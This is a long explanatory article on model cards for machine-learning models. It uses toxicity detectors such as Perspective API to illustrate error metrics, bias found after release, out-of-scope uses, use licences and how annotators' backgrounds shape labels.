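# Model cards: what they report about machine-learning models, and how they have been used to document abuse detectors

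## What a model card is and why it was proposed

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model. It describes the model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, the data used to build and test it, and how well it works for different groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for Perspective API, an abusive-comment detector from Google's Jigsaw unit.

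### From a score to a decision

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a comment filter, engineers collect many comments, have people (annotators) mark each one as toxic or harmless, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs roughly match those labels. A model that sorts items into classes is called a classifier.

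Most classifiers first produce a score. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Someone must then choose the decision threshold, which is the score above which a website acts. According to Jigsaw, as reported in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, most Perspective customers set it between 0.7 and 0.9.

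Suppose a detector scores 100 comments, ten of them toxic. That share is realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a test set of 31,866 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which annotators had marked 9.6% as toxic.

| Detector's score | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
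| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5 or below | 1 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags everything in the top two rows, which makes 17 comments. Eight of these are toxic. The other nine are false positives, harmless comments that the detector wrongly flags. Two toxic comments score too low and slip through, and these are false negatives. Three rates follow from the counts:

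- Recall is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic: 8 of 17, or 47%.

This detector leaves 90% of harmless comments unflagged, but more than half of its flags are wrong. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so the 10% it wrongly flags outnumber the toxic comments it catches. If the detector had the same recall and false positive rate on 50 toxic and 50 harmless comments, it would flag 40 of the toxic comments and 5 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 89%. Readers therefore need to know the mix of comments behind a precision figure to interpret it.

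Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 89% here, but a program that never flagged anything would get 90%. Google advises against relying on accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other, in its teaching material for developers.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. At 0.9, the detector flags only six comments and is right about five of them. Precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate drops to about 1%, but recall falls to 50%. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For comments, the better setting depends on what happens after they are flagged. A false positive wastes a minute if a moderator reads every flagged comment, but it removes a harmless comment if the site deletes them automatically.

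AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without needing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1.0 is perfect, as Google's *Classification* explains. The table has 10 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones, which make 900 pairs. A toxic comment gets one win for each harmless comment it outscores and half a win for each one in the same row. The five toxic comments in the top row each outscore 89 harmless ones and share the row with one more, so they get 89.5 wins each. The three in the second row get 85 each, the one in the third row gets 75.5, and the one at the bottom gets 35. The total is 813 wins out of 900, an AUC of 0.90. This AUC is respectable, but the same detector's flags are mostly wrong at a threshold of 0.7.

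### Errors that came to light after release

Mitchell and colleagues observed in 2018 that people who wanted to use someone else's model rarely got such figures. Documentation, where it existed, contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely failures, and there was no standard format for reporting them. Systematic errors emerged after customers had started using the models, and their examples included face analysis and comment filtering.

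Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who later co-wrote the model card paper, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This gap could not be seen in the products' overall accuracy, which was between 87.9% and 93.7% on the study's 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries.

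Customers also could not have found the gap by reading the companies' documentation. According to *Gender Shades*, none of the three companies reported results on existing benchmarks for the task or mentioned training data in its documentation. Microsoft acknowledged in its documentation that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise".

Jigsaw developed Perspective's toxicity model for filtering comments in 2017, and within months outsiders found that its scores changed with the names and identities mentioned in a sentence. In August, an outside developer reported in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) that the model rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to be toxic, and the same sentence with the name Shaniqua 21%. A month later, Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, relayed a finding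 by the technology site Engadget that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time".

Jigsaw had tested the model before users found the problem. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the company's own account, reports that the model did well on its test data and that the team also checked the annotators' labels for mistakes. The labels were correct, but most training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were abusive, and the model had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

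An overall score can easily hide a fault like that. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and measured an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary test comments. Early classifiers trained on the same data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in only 0.5% of the training comments. If it is about as rare in ordinary test comments, a model can misjudge nearly all the harmless comments that contain it with little effect on its overall score.

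Mitchell and colleagues wrote that such errors surfaced when "negatively affected users reported their experiences". That describes Buolamwini's case well but fits Perspective a little less well, since much of the early alarm came from programmers and journalists trying out test sentences. In both cases, though, outsiders told the developers about a pattern that the developers could have measured themselves.

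### What older industries did

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws on precedents from fields that had already faced this problem. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions, but machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard way to report them. The same comparison had already inspired a proposal for datasheets for datasets, which model cards were meant to complement.

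Mitchell and colleagues' other two precedents concern groups of people whom testers left out. They wrote that trials with only male participants had produced drugs that led to overdosing in women. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. They also wrote that crash testers began to use dummies with typically female characteristics only once studies had shown that a side impact was more likely to cause a serious head injury in a woman than in a man.

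The history of crash testing is more complicated than that. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing body, has used a small female dummy in its side tests since they began in 2003, because shorter people are more vulnerable to head injury in such crashes. But the institute also acknowledged, in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, that no dummy represented a woman of average size. According to Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias*, US regulators asked for a female dummy as early as 1980 but did not put one in a car until 2003. That dummy was a scaled-down version of a male dummy, as small as the smallest 5% of women by mid-1970s standards.

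Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, points out that regulatory and consumer tests still use an average male dummy to represent the average adult. Svensson tested average-sized male and female dummies in two models of car seat at 16 km/h and found that the results for one sex were not an adequate guide to the results for the other. This supports breaking results down by group. It also suggests that an industry can know about a gap in its standard tests for decades before closing it.

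### The proposal

Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, gave a University of Toronto address. One of the eight, Lucy Vasserman, worked at Jigsaw and had co-written the study of bias in Jigsaw's toxicity classifiers. Mitchell and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Atlanta, held from 29 to 31 January 2019. They recommended that every released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections.

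| Section | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type is it, what is the licence, and where can people send questions? |
| Intended use | Which tasks and users did the developer have in mind, and which uses are out of scope? |
| Factors | Across which groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings might performance vary, and which of these did the developer test? |
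| Metrics | Which measures and thresholds did the developer choose, why, and how did it estimate the uncertainty? |
| Evaluation data | Which examples did the developer test the model on, why those, and how did it prepare them? |
| Training data | Which examples did the model learn from or, if the developer cannot disclose that, how did they divide among groups? |
| Quantitative analyses | How well did the model do on each factor, and on combinations of factors? |
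| Ethical considerations | Does the model use sensitive data, what harms did the developer foresee, and what did it do about them? |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested, and what else should a user know? |

Much of a model card is ordinary record-keeping. The quantitative analysis is the demanding part, because "Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results for each group and for combinations of groups. It also calls for confidence intervals, which matter more when a developer divides the test data into small portions.

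For classifiers, they recommended listing four error rates together and explaining which ones the developer had prioritized. Two are the false positive rate and the false negative rate (2 of the 10 toxic comments in the table, at a threshold of 0.7). The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong (9 of 17), and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged comments that are toxic (2 of 83). They wanted all four because people on different sides of a system care about different mistakes. The operator of a surveillance system may want few false negatives, while the people under surveillance have more to fear from false positives. Ideally, they added, a digital card would have a slider that shows how the figures change with the threshold.

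"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that its list is not exhaustive, that developers can adapt it, and that a company need not reveal proprietary training techniques. The card was meant to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks, not to decide whether the model should be released.

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card. Machine-learning practitioners could track a model's performance over time, and developers of rival models could compare results. Software engineers could design products that allow for a model's known weaknesses, and organisations could decide whether to adopt the model. Policymakers could learn how a system might fail people. Individuals with some knowledge of the field could find out about ways to adjust or combine models. The people whom a model affects might use the card "to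 pursue remedies". Serving all these readers in two pages is difficult because they need different information. An engineer choosing a threshold needs the full set of error rates, whereas someone whose comment was removed from a newspaper's website mostly needs to know that a model was involved and how often it gets comments like theirs wrong.

### System cards and FactSheets

A model card is easy to confuse with a system card, which is a longer report on a deployed AI system that covers safeguards and risk tests as well as the model inside. *Policy Cards* (2025) defines both in roughly these terms. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises throughout the chain from data to model to product.

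*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, was published shortly before the model card paper. A FactSheet describes a finished AI service, which may combine several models. It imitates the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests.

### Who vouches for the card

A model card also relies on the developer's own account. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". A card can mislead even if everything in it is true. The developer of the hypothetical detector above could accurately report an AUC of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 10%, but leave out that most of its flags are wrong.

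Arnold and colleagues also worried that suppliers would pick flattering test conditions, so they wanted standard metrics and tests. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could standardise model cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They called the card one tool among many, alongside others such as third-party audits, "adversarial testing" in which analysts deliberately look for failures, and better ways for users to report problems. The people who typed polite sentences into Perspective in 2017 were already doing adversarial testing informally.

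## Intended use and unsuitable use

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. Mitchell and colleagues placed the intended-use section second on the card, before any results, partly to frame the statistics that come later.

### The three prompts

The section has three prompts. Under "primary intended uses", developers describe the tasks they intended the model for, as broadly or narrowly as they like. A plant-recognition model might cover the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest, and a developer who built a model simply to label images can write just that. Under "primary intended users", they state whether they built the model for hobbyists, businesses or entertainment, which gives a rough idea of how well it will handle unusual inputs. Under "out-of-scope uses", they name technologies that a reader might confuse with the model and related settings where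 someone might try to use it, and if possible recommend a model better suited to those uses.

Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope prompt from warning labels on food and toys, and from disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One of their sample sentences is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers people with colour images to the same research group's colour classifier.

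*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still includes all three prompts in its template and adds potential misuse to the out-of-scope uses.

### Four reasons for calling a use unsuitable

A toy label usually gives the reason for its warning, such as small parts that could choke a child. The sentence about 100 tokens gives no reason, and a developer might have any of at least four.

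A model card may call a use unsuitable because the developer never tested it. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a January 2021 model that matches images with written descriptions, limits it to English because OpenAI had not deliberately trained it in other languages or evaluated it on them. CLIP might work well in Spanish, but the card contains no evidence either way.

A developer may also list a use as unsuitable because the model performed badly when tested for it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) describes an IBM weather forecaster trained on data from the northeastern United States. IBM reported in its documentation that the model's predictions for other regions were very poor.

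The model may also measure something other than what the user wants to know. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues ruled out emotion detection because annotators had labelled smiles by physical appearance, not underlying emotion. People sometimes smile out of politeness, so a detector that matched every label could still be a poor indicator of happiness.

Finally, the developer may forbid a use. OpenAI put certain uses of CLIP in surveillance and facial recognition out of scope "regardless of performance of the model", saying there were too few testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

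A reader needs to know which reason applies because each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | What could make the use suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never tested | CLIP with Spanish descriptions | A test in Spanish with good results |
| Tested, with bad results | The weather forecaster in Oregon | Training on data from Oregon, then another test |
| Measures something else | The smile detector as a gauge of happiness | New labels that record emotion, and a model trained on them |
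| Forbidden by the developer | CLIP for surveillance | A change of policy at OpenAI |

Suppose a newspaper wants to run a toxicity detector on its readers' comments, most of which are shorter than 100 tokens, but the model card warns against using the detector on texts that short. If the developer only had long texts to test on, the newspaper could label a few hundred of its own comments and measure the detector's performance itself. If the developer tested short comments and the detector missed most of the toxic ones, the newspaper would do better to look for another model. The newspaper can't tell from the warning which case applies unless the developer adds the reason, such as "because we had no shorter texts to test on".

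OpenAI's card for CLIP is better than most on this point because it gives a reason for each exclusion. It puts "any deployed use case" out of scope because CLIP's performance varied with the categories a user asked it to choose between, so each task needed its own tests, which a reader can run. The card excludes surveillance under the same heading, regardless of test results.

A model card can also omit a bad result from its list of unsuitable uses. When the smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it might not suit a diverse audience. Their sample card describes the model as "particularly intended for younger audiences", but the only use it rules out is judging emotions, so readers have to find the problem with older men in the charts.

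*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of real documentation, found that developers also exclude uses they did not design the model for and uses where the stakes are too high, such as safety-critical systems. Excluding a use for its high stakes is often a judgement about test results, since an error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photos is too high for steering a car. *Building Trust* (2024) uses "out of scope" differently, for known faults that the producer cannot or does not intend to fix. Its example is a language model with no protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes.

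### Cards, usage policies and licences

Developers can list forbidden uses on a model card, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to them. An acceptable use policy also lists what users may not do with a model, and it binds them because the developer writes it into the terms of service or the licence. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit or close the accounts of people who break the rules. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and counted 127 distinct restrictions.

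A model card can advise against uses that the model's licence permits. EleutherAI wrote in its card for the language model GPT-NeoX-20B that the model was not for deployment as it stood and should not be used to interact with people without supervision. But it released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. A company that ignored the card and connected the model directly to its customer-service chat would not be breaking the licence. Similarly, Microsoft's card for Phi-2 puts production use without evaluation out of scope, but the model's MIT licence permits it.

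Contractor and colleagues proposed to close this gap with Responsible AI Licenses, which let developers share a model openly but attach legal conditions to its use. They drafted example clauses based on documented weaknesses. One bans using the weather forecaster to make predictions for anywhere outside the northeastern United States. Another covers a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative but struggles with sarcasm. It requires licensees to add human reviewers when they apply the classifier to informal speech or unfiltered social media. A licensee who broke such a clause could be sued for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property.

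A prohibition based on a test result can remain in force after the result is out of date. If someone improved the forecaster and showed that it worked in Oregon, the warning on the card would no longer matter, but the clause would still apply until the licensor changed it.

These licences are common, though far from the norm. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, 12.1% had one that restricts behaviour and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Some of the resistance to them comes from the open-source movement's principle that people should be free to run software for any purpose. Another difficulty is that the clauses vary. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024)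 argues for standard licences to avoid confusing users, with room for custom restrictions in fields such as medicine.

It is also unclear how enforceable the licences are. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that a licence normally depends on copyright, and that a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, may not be copyrightable. At that time, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court over such terms. In July 2026, Stanciuc reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI had sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using its Grok model to generate child sexual abuse material, the first such case. Such material is illegal regardless of a company's terms, so the case may not reveal much about whether developers can forbid lawful uses.

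Even a valid clause is hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues note that automated scanning can detect a licensed model inside a program but is worse at detecting what the program does with it. Klyman expects businesses to comply anyway, because they are wary of legal risk. A restrictive licence is therefore probably more effective against companies with lawyers than against anonymous individuals.

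### Hard cases

The three prompts assume that a developer knows roughly what a model is for. That works for a smile detector but not for a general-purpose language model. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. One had worked on a model that detected empathy in text and had found its use easy to define. He said of language models, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose." He found misuse just as hard to predict because anyone could download the model, and his list of unintended uses was largely guesswork.

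A card can get around this problem by excluding settings instead of tasks. Tang and colleagues reproduce an anonymised card that rules out using the model to assess people for jobs, education or credit, or relying on it for crucial automatic decisions. A bank can tell that this covers its loan applications, even though nobody has listed everything else the model can do.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a "Common Use" clause, under which a developer adds a use to the model card once it passes some threshold, such as a set share of users, and accepts reports of flaws in that use. This would stop developers from disclaiming responsibility for what most customers do with a model. But it requires usage figures, and developers who publish a model for download know little about how people use it afterwards.

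In the out-of-scope section of a model card, developers list unsuitable settings where people might try the model, so every good entry is a use they have foreseen. Perspective's sample card, for instance, rules out fully automated moderation, an obvious temptation for the operators of a busy website. When developers can foresee a harmful use, a warning may not be enough.

Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, argue that a disclaimer is sometimes not enough. They discuss a model that predicts prison terms, which its developers built for scientific research and did not intend for real courts. Smith and colleagues consider it best practice not to pursue such a task, because a tool built to study sentences can gradually come to be used to decide them. They acknowledge that the same model might help to expose biased judges, so following their advice could mean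 losing that benefit. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a review of benefits and risks before any release, which is a less strict condition. On either view, a disclaimer cannot replace the decision about whether to build or release the model.

A warning's effect also depends on the user. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* distinguishes out-of-scope use from malicious use, in which people know the risks and cause harm deliberately. A court official who has misunderstood what a prison-term model is for may well welcome a warning. Smith and colleagues also mention a technique for detecting fake reviews that could be used to generate them. A warning on its card against this use would not deter someone who intended to produce fake reviews.

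Some restrictions are so vague that they exclude nothing. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, which stipulates that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". They point out that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, puts "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" out of scope, but a company could call even a brief discussion of risks an adequate assessment. A useful test of a restriction is whether two people who disagree about a particular use could settle the question by checking a fact, such as the number of tokens or whether a bank is scoring loan applicants. The Falcon restriction fails this test because whether an assessment is adequate is a matter of judgement.

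The last hard case is a model that someone else has changed. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can make the original card wrong. A developer who fine-tuned CLIP on Spanish descriptions and tested the result might make the English-only limit obsolete, while another might break something that worked. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. They also note that fine-tuned versions often have sparser documentation. One of their interviewees did not report biases because he thought the published dataset already made them clear, and he supposed that other people might be checking.

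Tests must therefore be repeated after fine-tuning. A licence could in principle carry a prohibition over to later models and applications, but it seldom does. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Where the model's licence restricted particular uses, the application kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of links. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift from restrictive to permissive licences between models and their fine-tuned versions.

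### Do disclaimers shift the blame?

One could argue that all these statements exist to protect the developer, and some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees more or less agreed. One said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that people would know "we are not liable for anything". Klyman similarly criticises usage policies for shifting responsibility and legal liability from developers to users. Meta's licence for its Llama models even requires users to cover claims that third parties bring against Meta over their use of the model. Klyman's best example of the problem is a vulnerable person who turns to a language model for help with self-harm. It makes little sense to hold that person responsible for what the model produces.

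Without a stated scope, nobody can show that a use fell outside it. For example, a school might use the smile detector to monitor its pupils' happiness. If the card rules out emotion detection, parents can point to that sentence. If the card doesn't mention it, the school can argue that happy children smile and that nobody warned against this use. A stated scope also holds the developer to the listed uses. If one of them is finding smiling faces in a photo album and the detector fails at it, the developer cannot blame the user for choosing the wrong tool. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* applies this in its form for reporting flaws, which includes a question about how the flaw contradicts the intent and scope on the model card.

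This reply holds for a statement as specific as the smile detector's. It does not apply to the pasted disclaimer, which names no particular use that parents, schools and courts could compare with what happened. It also does not help Klyman's vulnerable user, who is unlikely to have read the terms. But some of the developers Tang and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to document appropriate uses because they worried that doing so might make them accountable for misuse. Their worry suggests that such statements do not always protect the developer.

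## What a card should say about training data

A developer who lists an intended use is predicting that the model will work for that use, and readers can judge that prediction better if they know what data the developer used. Mitchell and colleagues gave the card separate sections for evaluation and training data, but asked for much more information about the evaluation data.

### Unequal demands

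In the evaluation section, developers name the datasets they tested the model on, explain why they chose them and describe any preparation, such as dropping photographs without faces. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the datasets to include public ones that outsiders could use too, and to cover more than typical cases. For example, a developer whose model is for a workplace where the staff are very similar might test it on one dataset that matches the staff and another with people who could be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

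The training data section should mirror the evaluation data section "when possible". If the data are proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, the card should at least give "basic details about the distributions over groups in the data", plus anything else that would help readers anticipate biases. For a comment filter, that might include the share of training comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims.

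The difference makes sense if the aim is to check a developer's figures, since anyone with access to the model and the test data can rerun the test. But many faults begin in the training data, and a card that meets only the minimum can leave them out. In Perspective's early training data, "gay" and some other identity terms appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. A card could meet the minimum by reporting how many comments mentioned each group, without reporting how many of those comments annotators had marked as toxic, the figure that would have revealed the problem.

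The smile detector's sample card has one line on training data. It names the training portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, so readers can look up the pictures. The test photographs also came from CelebA. If CelebA's annotators had tended to mistake wrinkles for smiles, the model would have learned their mistake and the test would have counted it as correct. Readers therefore need to know about the annotators of both the training and test data.

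### Datasheets and data statements

Mitchell and colleagues left four details about annotators to separate documents, such as datasheets and data statements: who the annotators were, what instructions they had, what they earned and how often they agreed.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes questions for a dataset's creators to answer, covering each stage from the reason for creating the dataset to its maintenance. Creators explain whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how they checked that the sample was representative. They describe who collected the data (such as students, crowdworkers or contractors), what the collectors were paid, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it. They also describe any labelling. When Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American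 technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped together, so the final version spreads them across the stages.

Data statements cover language data and go into more detail about people. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) asked for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of both the people who wrote the texts and those who annotated them. They reasoned that annotators' backgrounds shape how they perceive what they read. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) updated the format and added links to several other records.

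| Detail about annotators | Datasheet | Data statement, 2018 | Data statement, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who they were | Type of worker | Demographics and relevant training | The same, plus their number and language proficiency |
| Instructions | Only as part of a general description of labelling | Demographics of the people who wrote them | Link to the instructions |
| Pay | Yes | No | Link to details |
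| Agreement | No | No | Yes |

So neither the datasheet nor the original data statement asked for all four details.

Bender and Friedman wrote a sample data statement for about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking programme, *My Kitchen Rules*. The annotators included 16 experts chosen for their understanding of feminism, of whom 13 were women and 12 were native Danish speakers. They also included 1,065 crowdworkers, but the statement gives only the regions they mostly came from. Someone planning to train a general abuse detector on these tweets would want to know these details. Bender and Friedman also proposed a summary of 60 to 100 words, which would fit easily on a model card. But their sample summary leaves out the cooking programme, so a card would still need a link to the full statement.

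*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before admitting a training dataset to their registries. In practice, documentation is often incomplete. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar abuse and found that 78 had no demographic information about the annotators and 23 had no definition of what the annotators were looking for.

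### Who decides what is toxic

These omissions matter because people disagree a lot about toxicity. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20 on a five-point scale, and each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. They earned $1 for a task that typically took 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour.

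All five people gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues picked many that were likely to divide people. Some of the disagreement was related to personal traits. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. They were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. If someone with none of these traits flagged 20% of comments, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would flag about 29% and a very religious person about 32%. None of the three traits is on the list of demographic details suggested for a data statement.

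In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Jigsaw researchers Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) studied the same question by comparing three pools of American annotators aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news-site comments, two-thirds of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

On average, the pools' ratings hardly differed. The odds that a control annotator would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those for an LGBTQ annotator, and the difference between the control and African American pools was not statistically significant. But on about 12% of individual comments, the control pool's average rating was at least one point away from the LGBTQ pool's on a four-point scale, and the figure for the African American pool was similar. The differences went in both directions. With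 only five annotators per pool, chance would produce some of these gaps, but 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. This suggests that annotators' backgrounds matter most for comments about identity, though such comments may also divide people within each pool.

Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in how often men and women called comments toxic, while *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' gender and ethnicity were consistent causes of polarised labels. These findings could both be right if men and women flag about the same number of comments but not the same ones, because the averages would hide their disagreement.

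One response is to ask the people a comment targets. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans label 6,822 posts about eight groups. Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. The posts were machine-generated, so the rate for real ones may differ. Outsiders were more likely to see harm that the group did not, but for posts about Asians they more often missed harm that the group saw. Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's labels as correct.

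That doesn't settle every case, because members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that simply dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders misses this. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting Perspective's decision threshold for each demographic group raised accuracy by at most 21%, while adjusting it for each individual raised accuracy by 86%. The second figure is probably inflated, since they fitted each personal threshold to one small batch of ratings. Still, a table of annotators' demographics can explain only part of the disagreement.

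### One comment, two labels

Goyal and colleagues published some of the comments that most divided their annotator pools. One reads, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control annotators marked it as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another describes homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. All five LGBTQ annotators marked it as toxic, but none of the control annotators did.

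To train a model, Goyal and colleagues used the share of annotators who marked a comment as toxic as its label.

| Comment | Label from the control pool | Label from the LGBTQ pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear for gay relatives | 0.8 | 0 |
| Homosexuality as a deviation | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose one developer trains a detector on the control pool's labels and another trains one on the LGBTQ pool's labels. From these examples, the first detector learns to flag the worried relative's comment and pass the insult, and the second learns the opposite. If both developers publish only the minimum, the training sections of their cards will be identical, because the comments are the same and mention the same groups in the same proportions. Adding the overall share of comments labeled toxic would barely help, because the disagreements largely cancel out, as they do in the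 bottom row.

Recruiting annotators at random would not solve the problem either. Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.5% of Americans identified as LGBTQ. At that rate, with five randomly chosen annotators per comment, about 79% of comments would have no LGBTQ annotator, and the labels on those comments would resemble the control pool's.

For a reader to notice, the first developer's card would have to include something like this:

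> Five US annotators aged 18 to 35 labelled each comment. None identified as LGBTQ or African American. Each label is the share of annotators who marked the comment as toxic. When five LGBTQ annotators labelled the same comments, their average rating differed from the original by at least one point on 12.5% of them, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity.

Supporting the last sentence is expensive because it requires a second round of labelling. A cheaper substitute is to report how often the original annotators agreed, but that can mislead on its own. For example, all five control annotators agreed that the comment about deviation was not toxic. High agreement is reassuring only if readers also know who the annotators were. A card can report this briefly, as *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) does when it discloses that all 16 of its annotators were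 men with training in machine learning and that most were not native English speakers.

Results also depend on the evaluation data. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's labels and tested all three on two public datasets. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's model had the highest AUC, at 0.792, and the African American pool's had the lowest, at 0.709. On Civil Comments, the order was reversed, with the LGBTQ pool's model at 0.869 and the African American pool's at 0.914. A developer could therefore make either model look better by choosing the test, which is a good reason for a card to explain why a test was chosen.

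### The exemption for proprietary data

There are good reasons to let developers withhold training data. Labelled comments cost money, and a competitor could train on them for free. A newspaper may have supplied its comments on condition that nobody else sees them. Gebru and colleagues accept that even a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk or accidentally reveal proprietary information. One of their questions is whether third parties have placed intellectual-property restrictions on the data, and an honest answer could help a copyright holder sue. For detectors of child sexual abuse images, publishing the training data would be a crime.

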